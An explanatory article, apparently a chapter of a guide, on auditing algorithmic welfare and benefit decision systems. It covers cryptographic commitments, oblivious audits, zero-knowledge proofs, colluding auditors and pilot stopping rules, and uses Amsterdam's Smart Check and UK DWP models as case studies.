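An auditor who sees only "yes" or "no" can hardly tell whether the answers are genuine without issued decisions or other known answers for comparison. Goyal and colleagues found little benefit in seeing a model's internals in their fairness study, but they reached a different conclusion when they studied false answers. They trained 1,500 small models on artificial data, mixed the models' genuine answers with false ones, and tested whether a detection program could tell them apart.

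When the program had only yes-or-no answers, it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. More queries and more computing power did not help. On average, adding the raw score raised the figure by 8 percentage points, the internal layer nearest the output by another 6, and the layer nearest the input by 5. The middle layer added almost nothing. A model's internal values retain traces of the input, while a "yes" is the same for every case.

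Even with all the internals, the average was only about 69 per cent, far too low to justify accusing a vendor over a single answer. As in the fairness study, the program had also been trained on about a thousand other models, which a real auditor would not have. Comparing answers with issued decisions is simpler and more conclusive.

### Committing to a model before the test

No published audit of a real decision system appears to have used the remaining safeguards in full. Godinot writes that cryptographic audit protocols have not yet been adopted because they are intrusive for the vendor and technically restrictive.

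The simplest method is a commitment. The vendor runs the model file and a long random number through a public formula that returns a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a different file, even a slightly altered one, that produces the same code. The random number keeps the auditor from learning anything about the model from the code.

In the protocol from *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the vendor sends this code before the auditor draws the test cases at random, so the vendor can't adjust the committed model to suit the test. The same order matters if the auditor plans to check only part of the evidence. According to *NanoZK* (2026), which describes proofs for language models, the vendor must commit to all of its proofs before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

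Someone still has to confirm that the committed file produced the test answers. An inspector bound to secrecy could recompute the code from the file, rerun some of the test cases, and check that the server handling real applications holds the same file. The pymetrics auditors did something similar without cryptography when they watched an employee train and release a model. A commitment also can't remove sampling error, so a model whose gap between groups is too large may still pass by chance.

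### Hiding the test cases among many others

In August 2026 Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed an "oblivious" audit, in which the vendor never learns which cases the auditor is testing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes these steps:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large set of candidate cases that resemble the people the system serves.
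2. The vendor runs the system on every candidate, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a code that commits it to that table.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of candidates and retrieves only their answers. For each one, the auditor sends an encrypted request, the vendor's computer combines it with the whole table, and the auditor decrypts the result.
4. The auditor calculates the group gap in the sample and compares it with the permitted limit.

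The vendor can see all the candidates but not which answers the auditor retrieved. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

The sample should include some cases whose genuine answers the auditor already knows, for instance from issued decisions. If a share s of the answers in the table are false, the chance that at least one of k known cases exposes this is

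1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the vendor can't recognise a known case. The more false answers a vendor needs, the likelier it is that the auditor will catch one.

In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide a gap one percentage point above the limit. In an oblivious audit, the vendor would have to reduce the gap across all the candidates, and by more than the excess, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than the gap in the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a vendor willing to accept a risk δ of failing could pass with this many false answers:

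(gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the sample and N is its size among the candidates. The theorem gives a number that would be enough, but a smaller number might also be enough. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's claim that the method forces a vendor to falsify many more answers.

The experiments have a related weakness, and the improvement in detection is probably smaller than the paper reports. In one experiment, a model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap of 16.4 percentage points between racial groups, and the limit was half that. Hiding the excess took 39 false answers out of 1,389 in an ordinary audit and, by the researchers' calculation, 156 out of 2,778 in an oblivious one. With 50 known cases, the chance of detection was 68 per cent in the ordinary audit and 90 per cent in the oblivious one. The comparison is uneven because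 39 false answers remove only half the gap, while 156 would remove all of it. By a standard approximation, about 94 false answers in the oblivious audit would have given the vendor the 80 per cent chance of passing that the researchers assumed, and the chance of detection would then be roughly 75 per cent. The other six comparisons have the same imbalance.

The method also works poorly when one group is small. In a collection of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the candidates, the chance of detection was only 2.8 per cent even with 50 known cases.

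After the initial setup, retrieving an answer from a 128-kilobyte table takes about a millisecond. The table has room for about a million yes-or-no answers. Running the system on every candidate requires more resources than retrieval. A regulator would also have to require the vendor to take part, and the candidates must resemble real applicants. Because the vendor knows the whole candidate set, the audit can't prove that the public gets the same answers, so the auditor still needs issued decisions for comparison. Godinot and colleagues tested the method on public datasets and call it a proof of concept.

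### Cryptographic proof of each answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The vendor commits to a model, then supplies each answer with a proof that this model produced it from the stated input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model.

Proofs are already fast for models that score rows of data, as many benefit and credit systems do. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that creating a proof took less than a second and checking it took between 0.14 and 0.33 seconds. Proofs take longer for language models, which are much larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists one system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) by a model with 13 billion parameters. A newer system on the same list handled 53 tokens a second with a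 model more than twice that size.

A vendor can also prove a result for a whole set of test cases. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a language model achieved a stated result on inputs chosen by the auditor. In tests on artificial inputs, using models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds and checking it took less than half a second.

Proofs for the test answers alone don't show which model the public gets. To show that, the vendor has to use the same commitment and attach proofs to real decisions, though not to every one. *Show Me You Comply* describes creating full proofs for a fraction of decisions and recording the rest in a log that the auditor can spot-check and nobody can alter unnoticed. If a proof takes half a second and an agency creates one for every hundredth decision, proving adds an average of 5 milliseconds per decision.

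Proofs can also cover the training data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the vendor commits to the training records and the model, and proves that training on those records produced the model. An auditor can later request a calculation on the records, such as the share of people in each district labelled as needing care, with a proof that the answer is correct. These proofs show which records the vendor used, but not whether the records are true. If an assessor overlooked someone's need for care, the proof of training would still be valid, because the vendor did train the model on that false label.

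### Auditors who collude with the vendor

These safeguards all work only if the auditor is honest. An auditor paid by the vendor may be lenient, but one who secretly works for the vendor can invent results. The risk is greater when several organisations pool their tests, as they might if none has enough cases alone. Hospitals, for example, might each submit their own patients' cases to the system and share only how many people were in each group and how many of them the system approved. Adding up accurate counts gives the correct overall gap in approval rates between groups, but nobody can check a count without seeing the cases behind it.

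Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose a defence called Auditopus. The auditors report in rounds, and Auditopus compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. It doesn't compare auditors with one another, because honest auditors who serve different populations will report different rates. Suppose an auditor has so far reported a 40 per cent approval rate for women. Of the next 150 women, about 60 should be approved, with a standard deviation of 6, so a count of 78 is three standard deviations too high. A report that is S standard deviations from the expected count gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so this one gets a weight of 1/16.

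Biswas and colleagues simulated audits of a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 colluding ones. The system was always unfair by their standard, but without a defence the pooled audit rated it fair in 97 per cent of runs. Taking the median of the auditors' reported rates reduced this to 24 per cent, and Auditopus reduced it to 3 per cent. The remaining failures all involved a system only slightly over the limit, where a small shift in the estimate changes the result. With 19 colluding auditors, Auditopus wrongly cleared that system in 20 per cent of runs.

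Auditopus detects inconsistent reports, which are not always the false ones. It also assumes that the organiser has verified every auditor's identity and that colluding auditors don't coordinate. A regulator could check reports directly by requiring auditors to keep their cases so that someone else can resubmit a random sample. Auditopus also assumes that the system treats auditors the same way as everyone else, so a pooled audit still needs a comparison with issued decisions.

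## Deciding what to do with the findings, before and after launch

When an audit proves that a system makes wrong decisions, the deployer still has to decide whether to switch it off. It has to weigh how large the error is, how many people it affects, how badly it harms them, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether a working appeal exists. It also has to consider what would replace the system, since the old process may make mistakes of its own.

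### Weighing the harm against the cost of a delay

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, and an audit finds that a new system would raise wrong refusals from 3 to 5 per cent of all decisions. That is 200 more people wrongly refused each month. The auditor has to state what the percentages are a share of, because if only 6,000 applicants are eligible and the two-point rise is among them, it affects 120 people.

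If the benefit is worth £400 a month and an appeal takes four months, even a person who wins goes without £1,600 in the meantime. Suppose a quarter of the 200 wrongly refused people appeal, and four in five of them succeed. The agency can truthfully report that 80 per cent of these appeals succeed, yet 160 of the 200 never get their money. An agency should judge an appeals process by how many of the wrongly refused people it reaches, and how quickly. Idaho's figure of 62 per cent of reviewed budgets going up doesn't show either.

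Suppose that correcting the labels before launch takes three months, and the agency loses £150,000 in savings each month. The delay costs £450,000 and spares 600 people a wrong refusal, which is £750 per person. Each of them would lose more than twice that while waiting for an appeal, so the delay is worth it even if a pound matters no more to a claimant than to the agency. With a rise of only 0.2 points, the delay would spare 60 people at £7,500 each, and the agency might do better to launch on time and have staff check every refusal before it takes effect.

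Vendors and agencies often say they can't afford a pause, so an auditor should ask how much one would cost. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary committee that its model for vetting advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years. The model had flagged about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. On these figures, a three-month pause would cost less than £420,000. The department added that its improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. The direct figure seems to count every rejected request as money saved, in which case wrong rejections would raise it.

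In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment of the same system, DWP considered the measured differences between groups alongside the size of the fraud, the safeguards and how quickly people received their money after a referral. These factors are sensible to consider, but an agency that considers them only after seeing the differences can always use them to justify continuing.

A model that only selects people for a check can still harm honest claimants, even though they keep their benefit. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman with a history of suicidal thoughts whose claim the Department for Work and Pensions reviewed repeatedly from August 2024. The department learned that the distress of the first review had led her to attempt suicide, and it began another less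 than three months after that one ended, although it is supposed to wait six. A complaints body later recommended an apology and £100, but money is a poor measure of this kind of harm. The reviews themselves caused the harm, so it would have been the same whether a person or a model had chosen her claim. An auditor of a selection model should count every needless check as an error that can do harm, and ask who is least able to bear one.

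### Silent runs and limited launches

In a silent run, the system scores real cases as they arrive while staff keep deciding them the old way, without seeing the scores. Afterwards the auditor compares the two sets of decisions. They will agree on most cases, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

Suppose the old process and the new system agree on 9,400 of 10,000 cases. In 350 cases only the new system would refuse, and reviewers find that 250 of those applicants are eligible. In the other 250 cases only the old process refused, and 50 of those applicants are eligible. The new system would therefore add 250 wrong refusals and remove 50, a net rise of 200, or two percentage points. Reviewers learn this by reading 600 files, before anyone has lost a benefit because of the new system.

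Reviewers should also read a random sample of the 9,400 agreed cases, since a model that learned from the old decisions will share many of their mistakes.

A silent run can't show what staff do when they see a score. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, points out that fraud examiners may rely too much on a risk score or drift towards familiar patterns, and argues that pilots should test how people use the tool as well as whether the model is accurate. Testing how people use it requires a limited launch, in which the system affects a small share of cases. If the deployer chooses those cases at random, the remaining cases show what would have happened without the system.

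The deployer should set the stopping rules before the first live decision. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), guidance for public servants in the UK, asks teams to draw up a test plan and use the evidence to decide whether to continue, change the idea, pause or stop. A numerical rule is harder to dispute. For example, staff might recheck 100 of the system's refusals each week before the letters go out, and stop the launch if 12 or more are wrong. If the agency tolerates errors in 5 per cent of refusals, a system exactly at that limit would trigger the rule by chance in about 4 per cent of ten-week launches. A system that is wrong in 15 per cent of refusals would trigger it in any given week about 84 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to ten errors would catch bad systems sooner, but would also stop about a quarter of ten-week launches of systems at the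 5 per cent limit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took most of these precautions with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city had reason to be careful because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). That scandal involved risk profiling and brought down the government in 2021.

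Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. The city projected that the system would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

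The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real data. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The training records were also unlike the applications the model would process, because more than half carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If 7 per cent is also the true rate, the odds at the threshold are (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93), or about 0.096, so a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real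 chance of only 9 per cent. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 to correspond to a real chance of 56 per cent.

Whether the first model was biased depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
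| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the others. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few deployers do, and found a bias in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

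To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among records labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other records. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups. The reweighting didn't change any labels, so any record that a biased or careless caseworker had mislabelled stayed mislabelled. The re-investigations could not reveal all such mistakes either, because the experts were answering the same loosely defined question.

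The reweighted model screened nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports places the live screening between June and August. The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women. The journalists also found that it flagged more people than before and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation.

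The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The sources also disagree about what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with over the same period. If Lighthouse is right, a change in who applied that summer could explain part of the results in either account.

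The pilot's size helps to explain the doubt about discrimination. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 per cent higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the numbers would be about 195 women and 160 men, and chance would produce a difference that large only about three times in 100.

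Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No sample can provide certainty, so almost any pilot would fail that condition. A usable rule would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to keep testing for about another 12 months.

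Others thought more testing would not address the main problem. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had advised the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs that the council objected to, such as year of birth, and continued. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the project, also recommended ending it, because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

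Smart Check cost an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The silent test was worth its share of that because it exposed the first bias before it harmed anyone. A second silent test on new applications, after the reweighting, might also have exposed the reversal. Stopping Smart Check also returned applicants to caseworkers whose screening the city had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

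### The DWP's test of a model for choosing reviews

In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether existing claims are correct, and millions of people will go through one in the coming years, according to Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026).

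A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer is consistent with the November test because a case review is formally a check for accuracy, though for the claimant it may differ little from a fraud investigation.

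The department can judge the model against its 2024–25 reviews. These found 20 per cent of claims to be incorrect, a smaller share than the department had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise to 25 per cent would require reviewing about 1,090 claims chosen by the model and the same number chosen the old way, and comparing groups would require more.

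An auditor should also ask what counts as "incorrect". In the case Disability News Service describes, the complaints body found that the department had itself given the woman wrong advice about the service charges on her flat. If review outcomes became training labels, a model could learn to select the kinds of claimant the department tends to advise wrongly.

### Repairing the system

Changing the threshold is the easiest fix and sometimes the right one. Smart Check flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this. But a new threshold only moves the line between approval and refusal. It doesn't change how the system ranks people, so it can't correct a ranking that faulty labels have distorted.

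Suppose a group contains 100 people with dementia, 70 of whom need home care, and 100 people with a physical disability, 40 of whom need it. Past assessors recorded physical needs correctly but missed half of the needs caused by dementia. The model therefore gives each person with dementia a score of 0.35 and each person with a physical disability 0.40, and at a threshold of 0.5 it refuses them all. A critic complains about the group's approval rate, so the vendor lowers the threshold for the group to 0.38. The system now approves everyone with a physical disability but still refuses everyone with dementia, including the 70 who need care. Correcting the labels and keeping the original threshold would produce the same approval rate, but the system would approve the people with dementia instead and refuse only 40 people who need care.

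A real repair corrects the source of the error. If the labels are wrong, reviewers correct them. If the model predicts a proxy for the outcome of interest, the vendor changes the target, for example by having a health model predict illness instead of cost. The vendor then retrains the model, and the auditor repeats the failed tests on cases not used in the repair.

After a fix, the auditor should also repeat the tests the model had passed. When Amsterdam reweighted its data by nationality, the gap in wrongful flags widened between full-time parents, whom the city had not looked at, and other applicants. When groups differ in their true rates, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise every measure at once, but better data can make it more accurate and narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

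Some faults have no practical fix. The Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* describes a Dutch municipality that used a model to select benefit recipients for re-examination. The municipality could not rule out that the model's inputs revealed people's nationality or origin, and it gave up developing an improved version.

### Finding and compensating the people affected

Retraining the model helps only future applicants, so the deployer should also rescore past ones with the corrected model. Staff should then review every case where the decision changes, because the corrected model can also be wrong and the applicant's situation may have changed. Rescoring is possible only if the deployer has kept the inputs, so an auditor should ask the deployer to keep them when the audit begins.

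The DWP is carrying out a correction on this scale. For ten years, until September 2025, its staff followed written guidance that misstated the law on averaging irregular earnings for carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. According to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), the department began reassessing cases in April 2026. It expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers, about one in eight. The government has provided £75 million over three financial years, which is at most £375 per case.

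Most of these carers don't need to do anything, since the department already has the information. Agencies should correct inherited errors the same way. If an agency asks people to apply for a correction, it will miss those who never knew that software was involved, or who gave up after the first refusal. The agency's letter to each person should say that the system was at fault, what the person is owed and how to dispute the new decision. Paying arrears doesn't make up for rent debts, interest or a period without care, so the agency also needs a way to compensate people for these.

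Rescoring will also identify people whom the old model favoured. Before it begins, the agency should decide whether to recover money from them. Those who answered every question truthfully could not have known about the error, and the threat of new debts would discourage people from cooperating with later audits.

### What the audit report must contain

A reader who was not there has to be able to tell what the findings apply to. The report should state:

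- **The system:** the model version, threshold, settings and dates, and how the auditor confirmed that this was the system in use.
- **The access:** what the auditor saw, who selected it, who ran the tests and who paid.
- **The data:** where the cases and outcomes came from, how many records dropped out and why, and whether the outcomes were independent of the training labels.
- **The tests:** every test, including those the system passed, with the definition of a wrong decision and the pass mark set beforehand.
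- **The uncertainty:** the number of cases in each group and the range around each result.
- **The gaps:** the groups, inputs and questions that the auditor did not examine.
- **The consequences:** the number of people affected each month, the recommended repair and the result that would show it had worked.

Lighthouse Reports sets a good example in its account of its methods by being candid about the limits of its access. It says that Amsterdam ran the tests and returned only totals, so the city could in principle have supplied false figures. It also says that the city could not reproduce how it had split the records into training and test sets, and that some results for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding would explain. Readers can use these admissions to judge which findings to rely on.

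The deployer should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model, the threshold or the training data, and whenever the law, the application form or the mix of applicants changes. Gradual changes have no such trigger, so Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as continuous monitoring for violations of a set limit. They note that the true outcomes may arrive late or never. A lender may wait a year to learn who defaulted, but it can compare approval rates, successful appeals and staff overrides by group every month. If any of these passes a limit fixed in advance, the lender can bring the full audit forward. The audit report should carry an expiry date, after which nobody may cite it as evidence that the system is sound.
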